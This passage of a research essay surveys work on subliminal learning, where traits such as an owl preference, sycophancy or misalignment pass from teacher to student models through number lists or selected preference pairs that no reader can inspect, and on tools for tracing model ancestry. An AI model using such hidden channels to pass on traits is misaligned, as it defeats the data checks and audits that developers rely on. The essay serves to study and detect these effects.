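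A positive reading is weak evidence by itself, because the students also scored positive on a decoy direction that Vo and colleagues built from two sets of questions about dolphins. For a better test, they took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's internal activity and that of the original Qwen, which had never had the trait, using the default prompt for both. They then added this difference to the original Qwen's activity while it answered with an empty prompt. At the strongest setting they reported, Qwen mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. It never mentioned owls when the differences came from control lineages.

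What the students had learned could therefore produce mentions of owls under an empty prompt, even though the students themselves produced none. At the strongest setting, however, the intervention was almost as large as the activity it modified, so the result doesn't show that a small intervention would make a student start mentioning owls.

The simplest explanation for the silence is that the student had attached the preference to words that were always present during its training. Nief, Fu and colleagues found strong evidence for this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). One of their Qwen students, which had learned a preference for wolves from numbers, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. For cats and eagles, they switched off everything the student had learned except at the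 word "Qwen" in the default prompt, and most of the preference remained. When they switched off only what it had learned at that word, very little remained.

A developer who tested such a student without its usual prompt might conclude that it had not inherited the trait. They might also attribute the wrong trait to the teacher, because the student's trait can differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to prefer, then measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 had changed. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" by more than its probability of saying "emerald", so a developer tracing the student's preference back through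 earlier models would be looking for the wrong colour.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Vo and colleagues did not adjust all of Qwen's weights. Like most researchers who study subliminal learning in open models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a compact correction:

W = W₀ + s B A

Here, s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin tables of numbers. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 64,000.

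Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the LoRA rank. With the default prompt, the wolf students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning did not pass on a preference for any animal they tried. The best rank also varied by trait; it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA settings and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour.

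*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect under full fine-tuning, but it treats low rank as part of how the effect works. In this account, an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the teacher is writing about. The paper calls this shift a steering vector. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers learns to shift its own activity in nearly the same way, and because the shift also affects answers about animals, the student comes to love cats.

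To test this account, they removed the shift from a teacher while it wrote numbers. Its students then learned almost no preference for cats, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they added the shift to a model with no instruction, its students learned the preference. Replacing the student's shift with the original model's activity in that direction removed more than half of the learned behaviour, so the account explains much of the effect but not all of it.

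It also predicts which traits will pass to students. Blank and colleagues added the shifts for 16 animals directly to the starting model. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the model's favourite animal, and students trained on numbers didn't learn those preferences either.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Nief and colleagues themselves found that, below rank 64, a single direction in the learned correction accounts for most of the effect, as one would expect if the student were learning a steering vector. The groups disagree mainly about whether people who use full fine-tuning still need to worry.

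They probably can't. Nief and colleagues compared the ranks at one learning rate, but low ranks need a higher learning rate than high ranks do. When each rank has a suitable learning rate, low ranks also pass on the trait. High ranks and full fine-tuning need more data. With hundreds of thousands of different number lists, full fine-tuning passes on animal preferences too, and large developers can easily generate that much data. Low rank therefore makes the effect much easier to produce in a small experiment, but it is not required.

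There is also a puzzle about the optimizer. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, students learned the preference with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, the method that the theorem covers. They traced the difference to a small fraction of the LoRA weights that had huge gradients. Under plain gradient descent those weights dominate every update and drown out the weak, steady signal from the teacher, whereas Adam scales each weight's updates separately. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says only that the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher. A step can satisfy that and still do almost nothing for cats. (Another group did get plain gradient descent to work by tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result.)

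### Choosing the data instead of writing it

Using another company's model to produce training data may not protect a developer from effects like subliminal learning, even if subliminal learning itself only works between models with the same starting weights. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect that crosses from one family of models to another. The teacher model selects examples from an existing dataset rather than writing new ones, so its influence comes through judging.

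The dataset consists of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The teacher scores every pair twice, once with a system prompt that describes the trait and once without. The score is

[log P(preferred | trait) − log P(rejected | trait)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

where P is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. Suppose the trait is answering in Spanish, and the pair consists of two English answers about gardening. With the instruction to use Spanish, the teacher finds the preferred answer 6 times as likely as the rejected one, and without it 5 times as likely. The score is ln 6 − ln 5, or about 0.18.

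A reader can't see anything meaningful in a single pair with a score like this, and training on it hardly affects a student. But Aden-Ali and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring pairs, and many small effects in the same direction add up. Students trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for more worrying traits. Training on pairs that a teacher had selected for sycophancy or misalignment increased those traits in several student models, compared with training on a random selection from the same dataset.

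It is still uncertain why ordinary text should work across models when lists of numbers mostly fail. Vo and colleagues cite a conjecture by Aden-Ali and colleagues that different models represent number sequences differently, and suggest rerunning their own lineages with ordinary language, whose statistics different models would share.

Lecture notes from MIT argue that these effects bring out tendencies the student already had and transmit no entirely new information. That seems right for the cases so far. Qwen knew about owls before it saw any numbers, and a model that had never encountered Spanish could not have learned it from English answers about gardening. So the student's starting weights are as much a part of the origin explanation as the teacher is. The teacher explains why the student favours owls over the other animals it knows about.

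### When each generation keeps its weights

Traits that show openly in the training text behave similarly over several generations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on the previous model's answers. When every generation started from the original weights, the traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models wrote free-standing documents instead of answers, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

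The few increases were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues started with 24 examples, but when they started with 26, it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Growth also tended to ruin the models' writing, and one optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

Traits did reliably grow, sometimes to an extreme, when Roe and colleagues trained each generation from the previous one's weights. They used preference optimisation, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When they restarted from the original weights each time, the growth mostly disappeared. Vo and colleagues also restarted every generation, so the slow decay they found might not carry over to a company that keeps updating one model.

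Training that keeps a model's weights can also keep the optimizer's state. Adam stores a running average of past gradients, the momentum that also appears in Lion's formula. Suppose two students have the same weight of 0.5 and give identical answers, but one has a momentum of −0.2 left over from a teacher's numbers and the other has none. If the next batch of data gives both a gradient of zero, the second student's weight stays at 0.5. The first student's weight still moves to 0.5018 under a simple momentum rule with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum that shrinks by a tenth at each step.

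*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, August 2026) showed that this can happen with subliminal signals. Xu trained one small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls and another on numbers from a neutral teacher, then stopped using either teacher's data. Transplanting only the momentum from the owl teacher's student into the neutral teacher's student changed neither its weights nor its outputs at first, but differences grew as training continued on other data. Transplanting the weights and momentum together reproduced nearly the whole effect on final behaviour, while neither did so alone.

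The later data also determined which way the effect went. Xu started three specially constructed continuations of training from the same stored difference. In one, the owl numbers almost doubled the likelihood of the owl answer relative to a comparison answer. In another they cut it by about half, and in the third they hardly changed it. Across 42 ordinary continuations, which differed in the random order of the data, the owl numbers made owl answers more likely in 29 and less likely in 13. Xu could predict the direction in all 42, but only by taking all of the later training into account.

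These continuations lasted only eight or sixteen updates, so they don't show how long such a memory would matter in a full training run. The memory can't explain how the owl preference passed through ten generations, because each of those students began with a new adapter and had no momentum to inherit. But when a developer resumes training from a saved checkpoint, the training record has to include the saved optimizer state as well as the starting weights. Two runs with identical weights, data and settings can end differently if an earlier model's output changed the optimizer state in one of them.

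### What a reader can find in the record

A complete training record still screens off the teacher, but a reader can't see the trait in the numbers the way they could in a file of answers that all end with a question. Even with the whole file, it therefore helps to know which model wrote the numbers and what that model was like. The *Nature* version concludes that safety evaluations may need to cover where models and their training data came from.

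Other methods can sometimes reveal the trait in the data. One is to train a copy of the right starting model on the data and see how its behavior changes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes another, SALVE, which searches for a system prompt under which a model best fits the training data. For preference pairs that a teacher had selected for sycophancy or misalignment, the search found prompts that identified the trait. For pairs selected at random from the same dataset, it almost always returned generic prompts.

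Both methods need a model as well as the data, and for number lists that model must be closely related to the student. A list that gives one model a preference for owls usually has no such effect on a model from another family, so inspecting the file alone cannot show whether it is safe to train on.

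## Tracing the models that open models were built from

Training data can carry traits that no reader can see, so it helps to know which models wrote, filtered or scored it. Much of this information is public because some developers publish their data and code, but it is scattered. A technical report may name a dataset, the dataset's web page may mention a filter, and only the filter's page may name the model whose ratings the filter was trained to copy.

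Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, describe ModSleuth, a system that automatically traces the earlier models a model was built from. They ran it on four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super from the chip company NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, which also runs the main website for sharing open models.

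### How ModSleuth joins up the documents

ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It first collects a release's official sources, which include papers, code, blog posts and the "cards" that describe each model or dataset. It then lists every model and dataset mentioned in them and works out which names refer to the same thing. A model may appear as "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper but as a specific checkpoint in the code, and datasets often have internal nicknames. If the sources don't make the match clear, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer name.

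Next, ModSleuth rereads the sources and records the links between models and datasets, each with a description and a supporting passage. It rejects links without evidence. When sources conflict, an audit stage examines the disagreement and refers unresolved cases to a person. ModSleuth then repeats the whole procedure for each model or dataset it has found.

Adhikesaven and colleagues count two kinds of dependency as links and exclude ordinary citations. A direct dependency affects the model's training or weights, whether immediately or through something upstream, such as the data used to train a filter. An indirect dependency affects the developers' decisions without entering training, as when they evaluate with another model or adopt a method from someone else's paper.

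The combined graph has 1,083 models, 1,443 datasets and 9,112 links, in chains of up to eight steps. Most of the links connect sister models and other relatives that fed into none of the four releases, but 1,654 verified links lead to one of those releases. ModSleuth found 1,060 of these while investigating the release they lead to. The best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, found 314. For DR Tulu, which has a short history, GPT-5.5 Pro found slightly more links than ModSleuth, 46 compared with 44.

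To check accuracy, the researchers first tried to build a correct graph by hand, but after many hours on one model, the graph was still not reasonably complete. Instead, they had Claude models read the evidence for each link, search the web for support, and label the link verified, refuted or unclear. Only verified links count in the totals. This check can't reveal missing links, and a Claude checker may share a Claude agent's misreadings, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. ModSleuth also finds only what developers have declared, so a secretive company's model can seem to have hardly any ancestors.

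Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, did similar work by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. Their map of Olmo 3 has 1,357 links, while ModSleuth's graph has 481 verified links. The two teams count links differently, but such a large gap suggests that ModSleuth missed many links.

### From Llama's ratings to SmolLM3

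One of ModSleuth's chains begins with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which rated texts for their educational value. Developers used those ratings to train a smaller model, finemath-classifier, which helped filter mathematical web pages for the FineMath dataset. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, and its model card lists the dataset but not Llama. The connection to Llama appears only on the classifier's card.

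Llama influenced SmolLM3 through a classifier that learned to imitate Llama's ratings, so SmolLM3 need not have been trained on any text Llama wrote. If Llama gave low ratings to chatty explanations on internet forums, the classifier would learn to do the same, FineMath would contain fewer of them, and SmolLM3 might explain mathematics more like a textbook.

FineMath screens off Llama's ratings, but it doesn't contain the rejected pages, so someone who wants to know why it has so few forum posts has to look at the classifier and then at Llama. This chain doesn't show that Llama was biased against forum posts, and the classifier could have introduced a bias of its own.

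Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve other language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether this rule covers ratings used to train a filter.

### Hidden ancestors and other patterns

Adhikesaven and colleagues sort their findings into six patterns. Two of them, ancestors hidden behind an intermediate step and possible licence problems, appear in the SmolLM3 chain. DR Tulu has a hidden ancestor too. Its main paper says that OpenAI models generated the training data, but an appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. (A default setting is good evidence but not proof that the developers used that model.)

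Models also often choose or reward training examples that they did not write. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, and the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super was built from a Qwen3 model. The same few models turn up repeatedly (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct alone appears 70 times as a writer, filter or judge), so models from rival companies can easily share an ancestor.

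Training code often gives details that papers and model cards leave out, and almost a quarter of the links in the graph appear only in that code. Training can also reuse parts of benchmarks. Olmo 3's training prompts include constraints from IFEval, a test of following instructions that Ai2 also uses to evaluate the model. A high IFEval score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability.

The last pattern is careful practice, as at Ai2, which rebuilt three existing datasets with Qwen models in place of the original teachers. When it used a mixed collection of reasoning examples, it kept only those that did not involve Llama. Even a careful developer's public record can change. Ai2 later removed some documents from the dataset it had published for reproducing one of the Olmo 3 models, so training on it today does not repeat the original run.

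Of the 1,654 verified links, only 28 involve a model built directly from another model's weights. In 350, a model generated, filtered or otherwise processed the training data. A model descends from another *by weights* if its training started from the other's weights, and *by data* if it trained on text the other generated. A model can have one ancestor by weights and a different one by data. For example, DeepSeek trained Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model, so the resulting models descend from Qwen by weights and from R1 by data.

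### Finding copied weights

When documents are missing or unreliable, investigators can look for signs of ancestry in the models themselves. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) test whether two models share copied weights.

Most language models are stacks of blocks. A block takes a list of d numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights W_in, applies a simple function, multiplies by a second table W_out, and adds the result to the original list. Thakur and Khoury leave out the function and multiply the tables together, which gives a single d-by-d table:

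M = W_out W_in

Training tends to make the diagonal of M large, even in models with nothing in common. To remove this general effect, they subtract the average diagonal value from every entry on the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They compare what remains in the two models, block by block, and average the results. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

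For example, suppose one model's table has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), and an unrelated model's table has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, −3). Their similarity is a misleading 0.62 because both diagonals average −2. Subtracting that average from the diagonal entries leaves (−1, 1) and (2, 1) for the first model and (1, 0) and (1, −1) for the second, and the similarity falls to 0.

The method needs the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width, but it needs no data and doesn't have to run either model. Thakur and Khoury tested it on small language models whose history they controlled.

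| Relation to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to save space | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| 30–70% of weights deleted | 0.937 |
| Distilled into a model with fresh weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

Among public models, Llama 2's chat version and another descendant, Vicuna, scored above 0.99 against the original. CodeLlama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with a similar design all scored below 0.001. Shuffling a model's neurons without changing its behaviour did not hide its ancestry.

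The score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. It also doesn't show who wrote the training data. In the experiment that passed an owl preference through ten generations, every student started from the same Qwen weights. Students in the owl lineages and the control lineage would presumably all score close to 1 against Qwen, so the score would not show which of them had learned from a teacher that preferred owls.

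Researchers define ancestry in different ways. The benchmark in *Stemma* (2026), which needs only a model's answers, counts distilled models as relatives, whereas Thakur and Khoury count a student that starts from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher.

### Models that answer alike

LLM DNA measures behaviour instead of weights. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, ask a model 600 questions from six standard benchmarks, and a second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They join the lists together and use a random projection to compress them into 128 numbers, the model's "DNA". In theory, for two models f and g,

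c₁ d(f, g) ≤ |DNA(f) − DNA(g)| ≤ c₂ d(f, g)

where d(f, g) is the difference between the models' behaviour and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. Models that behave alike therefore have similar DNA, and models that behave differently do not.

This works for any model that answers questions, including one behind a company's paid service. Wu and colleagues applied it to 305 models. They trained a classifier to separate 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related from 83 random pairs, and held back a fifth of the pairs for testing. With the best settings, the classifier ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99.4% of the time. The test was probably fairly easy, because the models came from 153 organisations and most random pairs would have had little in common.

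The name "DNA" overstates what the method shows, because two models can have similar "DNA" from learning the same text, without either being built from the other. Wu and colleagues define evolution as any sufficiently small change in behaviour, which includes distillation as well as fine-tuning. When the classifier linked models that Hugging Face did not list as related, Wu and colleagues argued that many of the pairs were real relatives missing from the records. That is plausible for two Qwen models but less convincing for Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different developers.

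*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) clearly shows that models can be similar without sharing an ancestor. It compares the words that models' later layers favour in response to 250 fixed questions. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary almost eliminated the gap (0.35 against 0.33), but the separately trained models were still at least as similar as those with a shared base.

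### Working out which model came first

Fine-tuning can also leave evidence of the order in which models were made. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. A child model, fine-tuned from its parent, keeps much of the parent's improvement on the parent's training text and also improves on its own.

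For each task, they calculate how much more probable one model finds a set of examples than another does, using the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). They then score each possible parent f of a model m:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest improvements from f to m, and δ_min is the lowest value, which is negative if m does worse than f on some task. A true parent should differ from its child only by one clear improvement.

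Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B.

| Possible parent and child | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base → B | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A → B | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The highest score correctly identifies A as the parent of B. To reconstruct a whole family, an algorithm picks the tree with the highest total score.

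Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. With the actual training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. With new examples of the same kind, it was right 56% of the time, not much better than the 51% for a method that compares only the models' outputs. The likelihoods seem to depend more on which examples a model has seen than on which skills it has learned. The method also assumes that the investigator knows the fine-tuning tasks and has every model in the family, and that no model has two parents.

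Likelihoods can identify a model's teacher as well as its parent. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with an earlier version of itself. Suppose the average loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, falls from 1.5 in the earlier version to 0.9 in the student on teacher A's answers, and from 0.6 to 0.5 on teacher B's. A is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.6 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's. The student's loss is still lower on B's answers because they are easier to predict.

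In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, this comparison identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while the student's likelihood alone identified it for only two. The tests assumed a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas Olmo 3 has links to about 90 models from outside Ai2.

The owner of a teacher model can make its students easier to detect by watermarking its text with a statistical preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector found the watermark in about 80% of texts by students trained on watermarked text, and in about 1% of texts by students of unmarked teachers.

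### Which routes leave evidence

A model can inherit from an earlier one through copied weights, as well as through data, judging or design. Tracing methods differ in which of these routes they can detect.

| Method | Copied weights | Data route | Judging route | Design route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSleuth | If documented | If documented | If documented | Borrowed methods only |
| Residual signatures | Yes, without direction | No | No | No |
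| LLM DNA | Only as similarity | Only as similarity | Not separately | Not separately |
| Fine-tuning path inference | Yes, with direction | Shows the data used, not its author | No | No |
| Distillation detection | No | Yes, among listed teachers | Untested | No |

Documents are the best source for tracing which earlier models judged or filtered a model's training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that filtering and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights, yet a teacher can give a student a new trait just by selecting preference pairs. An influence can therefore be very important but almost impossible to recover without the developer's help.

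Knowing for certain that one model was built from another doesn't show that a particular flaw passed between them. A fine-tuned model may have lost its parent's flaw or acquired the same one elsewhere, and telling these cases apart takes a separate test. Records that connect a particular fault with particular training text help more than a graph that shows only which models were built from which. For example, Hong and colleagues cite Claude 4's technical report, according to which an early version of the model accidentally trained on hallucinated text from Claude 3 and then produced the same hallucinations.

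None of these methods can reliably detect the design route. ModSleuth's closest category is "inspired by", which covers borrowed methods. For example, SmolLM3 handles separate documents within a training batch in much the same way as Llama 3 did. People at Meta published that technique, and people at Hugging Face, not Llama 3, chose it for SmolLM3. If a model had made the choice, ModSleuth would have no type of link to record that.

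Hong and colleagues leave out AI-written training code because they see little evidence that it affects what the finished model does. That is reasonable for a faster kernel, but not for Claude's choice of alignment training methods. Neither a distillation detector nor a residual signature would reveal Claude's role, because most of those methods used text that the small model itself had written. The detector would find no outside teacher, and the signature would match the trained model to its own earlier version.

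Developers could fill this gap by using their own logs to record which model proposed each training objective, data mixture or reward, what alternatives it considered, and who approved the choice. The short papers that Claude agents wrote in the alignment experiments are a partial example of such a record. Recording only which model wrote the code would not help much. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, so almost every new model there would get the same label.

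## How far back an explanation has to go

Even a complete log of which model wrote, judged or designed what would not settle how much of that history an explanation should include. The explanations in the main cases so far differed in how far back they went.

| Case | Route | What an earlier model passed on | Can a reader see it in the record? | Where the explanation stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
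| Disco103 | Design | A learning rule | No, the rule is 754,778 numbers | At the rule's memory |
| Claude's alignment training | Mostly design | A choice of methods and data | Yes, with a stated reason for each method | At the published literature and the score |
| Goblin metaphors | Probably data, perhaps judging | A verbal habit | Yes, with a word search | At the Nerdy reward |
| Owl preference | Data | A preference | No, the text is only numbers | At 90 answers about owls |
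| SmolLM3's mathematics pages | Judging | Ratings of web pages | Partly, since the rejected pages are missing | At Llama's ratings |

The reasons for stopping differed too. Vo and colleagues could stop at the 90 answers because they had put the owl preference there themselves. OpenAI stopped at a reward it could remove. The SmolLM3 explanation stops at Llama partly because Meta has only partially documented Llama's training. One could also argue that none of these explanations needed to go further back than the last training run.

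### The case for stopping at the last training run

The training record determines the successor model, and earlier models affect the successor only through that record. So for anyone who has the record, facts about earlier models add nothing to an explanation of the successor.

Suppose an older model writes some of a new model's training text, and the flaw in question is inventing citations. If the older model has the flaw, it taints the record with probability 0.8, meaning that it puts in enough invented citations to matter. A sound older model does so with probability 0.1, perhaps by copying from a bad web page. A tainted record gives the new model the flaw with probability 0.9, and a clean record with probability 0.05. The new model's chance of having the flaw is then

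flawed ancestor: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

sound ancestor: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

An auditor who knows nothing about the record should care a great deal about the older model. But if the auditor knows the record is tainted, the probability is 0.9 whichever model wrote the text.

Usually the auditor has only partial knowledge of whether a record is tainted. Suppose a content check never flags a clean record but misses half of all tainted ones, and it has not flagged this one. If the ancestor is flawed, the chance that the record is tainted and the check missed it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance that the record is clean is 0.2. The probability that the unflagged record is tainted is therefore 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the ancestor is sound, the same calculation gives 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05.

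| What the auditor knows about the record | Chance of the flaw, flawed ancestor | Chance of the flaw, sound ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.135 |
| It is tainted | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It is clean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The check raised no alarm | 0.62 | 0.09 |

Passing the check lowers both probabilities but raises the ratio between them from about 5.4 to about 6.5. So the ancestor matters relatively more after an imperfect check than before it.

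The check is even less informative if the older model runs it. A model that invents citations might overlook invented citations in other text. If it missed 90% of tainted records, finding none would lower the chance of the flaw only from 0.73 to 0.72. Almost any content check would miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

### Testing the argument

The argument doesn't need the record to completely determine the successor. In the example, a tainted record still left a 10% chance of no flaw, yet it screened off the ancestor. This works as long as the remaining chance has nothing to do with the ancestor. Random rounding errors on a chip mostly meet that condition. A log that omits the optimizer's saved state might not, because an ancestor's text can leave a trace in that state.

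Ancestors affect a model's weights only through the record, but they can affect what people would call its behaviour in other ways. An older model might write the finished model's system prompt or filter its answers. It might also grade the test that measures the flaw, in which case the reported rate of the flaw depends on the older model even if the actual rate does not.

Selection is a more awkward case. Suppose a company trains five candidate models, one of which invents citations, and an older model with the same blind spot picks that one for release. The candidate's own record is enough to explain why it has the flaw, but an explanation of why the company released it must also mention the older model.

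The more basic problem with the conclusion is that the same reasoning would also exclude the training record. The ancestor adds nothing to a *prediction* once the record is known, but the record also adds nothing for anyone who has the finished weights, because they can predict the model's answers without knowing how it was trained. Leaving out both would leave only a mechanism explanation.

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* shows how general the problem is. In Yablo's terms, one event screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have happened with the first event and without the second. Superproportionality is the demand that a real cause never be screened off by any rival candidate. Yablo rejects it with an argument adapted from Bertrand Russell. A cause always works through something in between, and once that intermediate event happens, the effect would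 follow even without the earlier one. Under this demand, then, no cause could come before its effect by any interval at all. Russell aimed the argument at the whole idea of cause, but Yablo thinks it works better against the demand. Rejecting the demand seems right, since it would imply that lighting a fuse never causes an explosion.

Laland and colleagues draw the same distinction with diagrams. If X changes Z only by changing Y, then X and Z are independent given Y, and X is an *indirect* cause of Z. An ancestor is an indirect cause. Replacing the flawed ancestor with a sound one, and letting the record change accordingly, lowers the chance of the flaw from 0.73 to 0.135. The ancestor therefore makes a difference, but this doesn't settle whether it is the best cause to mention.

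### When an ancestor is the better-sized cause

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet target, the cause that fits is the target's redness. Its being scarlet is too narrow a cause, because she would have pecked at any other red, and its having a colour is too broad, because she would have ignored blue. Yablo calls this kind of fit *proportionality*.

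Philosophers disagree about whether a badly fitting causal claim is false or merely unhelpful. James Woodward, whose theory defines causes by what would happen under intervention, takes the milder view in *Proportionality* (2021). In his view, the claim about colour is false, since changing the target from red to blue would stop the pecking, but the claim about scarlet is true and only leaves something out. How much a claim leaves out can vary. Woodward accepts Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober's point that if a formula gives 6 for both X = 3 and X = 22, X = 3 can still be the cause of the 6.

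An exact training record is more specific than the explanation needs, as "scarlet" is when "red" would do. The new model that learned to end its answers with questions would have learned the same habit from a different ten thousand answers that ended that way, so "most of the training answers ended with a question" explains the habit better than the full text does. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, describes the general pattern, in which fine details matter on their own but some become irrelevant once the higher-level fact is known.

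However, that is still a fact about the record, not about the older model that wrote it. Yablo's principle is for comparing a cause with its own parts, or with something it is part of. The older model isn't part of the record, so the principle gives no way to choose between them.

Woodward's idea of omission is more helpful when several successors share a flaw. Suppose the older model writes separate training sets for ten new models, with the same probabilities as before. If the older model is flawed, an average of 7.3 of the ten will have the flaw. Cleaning up one new model's record reduces that average to about 6.6, while starting with a sound older model reduces it to 1.35. Explaining the flaws one record at a time gives a true explanation of each, but leaves out the single change that would have prevented most of them.

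However, Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, also values stability, roughly how well a causal relation holds when other circumstances change. Stability tends to favour the nearer cause. A tainted record is likely to produce the flaw whoever wrote it, but an ancestor's influence depends on how developers sample and filter its text. The owl teachers, for example, all showed the same preference but differed greatly in how much of their text passed the filter.

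The lists of numbers at first look like the strongest case for citing the ancestor. Yablo borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. Many different brain states would count as that desire, and no manageable anatomical description covers them all, so the desire explains the jump better than any one of them does. Similarly, the number lists that make a Qwen model prefer owls seemed to have nothing in common except that an owl-loving Qwen model would write them.

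They may have more in common than that. Tang (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made artificial lists that matched how often a teacher used each number but ignored the prompt and the order of the numbers. Students trained on these lists still acquired a substantial part of the teacher's preference. A table of frequencies, which is a fact about the record, therefore explains much of what the teacher seemed to explain, though nobody would know which frequencies to look for without the teacher. It is unclear how this result fits with the earlier finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

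Tang also found that preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. That weakens the rule, drawn from the original experiments, that teacher and student must share a starting model or behave alike, so an auditor can't rule out a model as an ancestor just because it belongs to a different model family.

Looking for a better-sized cause can also lead to one that is too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's approach can favour explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty. For example, "Something in this model's history was enough to make it invent citations" covers every history that would have produced the flaw, but it is useless. The cause should be something a developer could have replaced, such as a particular judge or a particular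 model that wrote the data.

### Why a lineage has the flaw at all

An auditor might explain each model's flaw by its parent's flaw, and the parent's by the grandparent's. This may not explain why the lineage has the flaw, but an argument in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* suggests that it does. The character Cleanthes says that someone who has been shown the cause of each of twenty particles can't reasonably ask for the cause of all twenty. Paul Edwards later defended the same idea, now called the Hume–Edwards principle.

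Burke (1984) argues in *Hume and Edwards on 'Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?'* that the principle fails for an endless past. Suppose matter has always existed, and we explain its existence at each moment by its existence earlier, together with the conservation of matter. That explains why matter has always existed rather than only some of the time, but not why there was ever any matter. Burke's counterexample is a duck that appears on a table with no first moment of existence, only a last moment at which it did not yet exist. We can explain the duck's existence at every later moment by its existence slightly earlier, but we still don't know why there is a duck on the table.

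Burke does not object to the individual explanations. A parent model's flaw can be a good explanation of its child's flaw even if nobody can explain the parent's.

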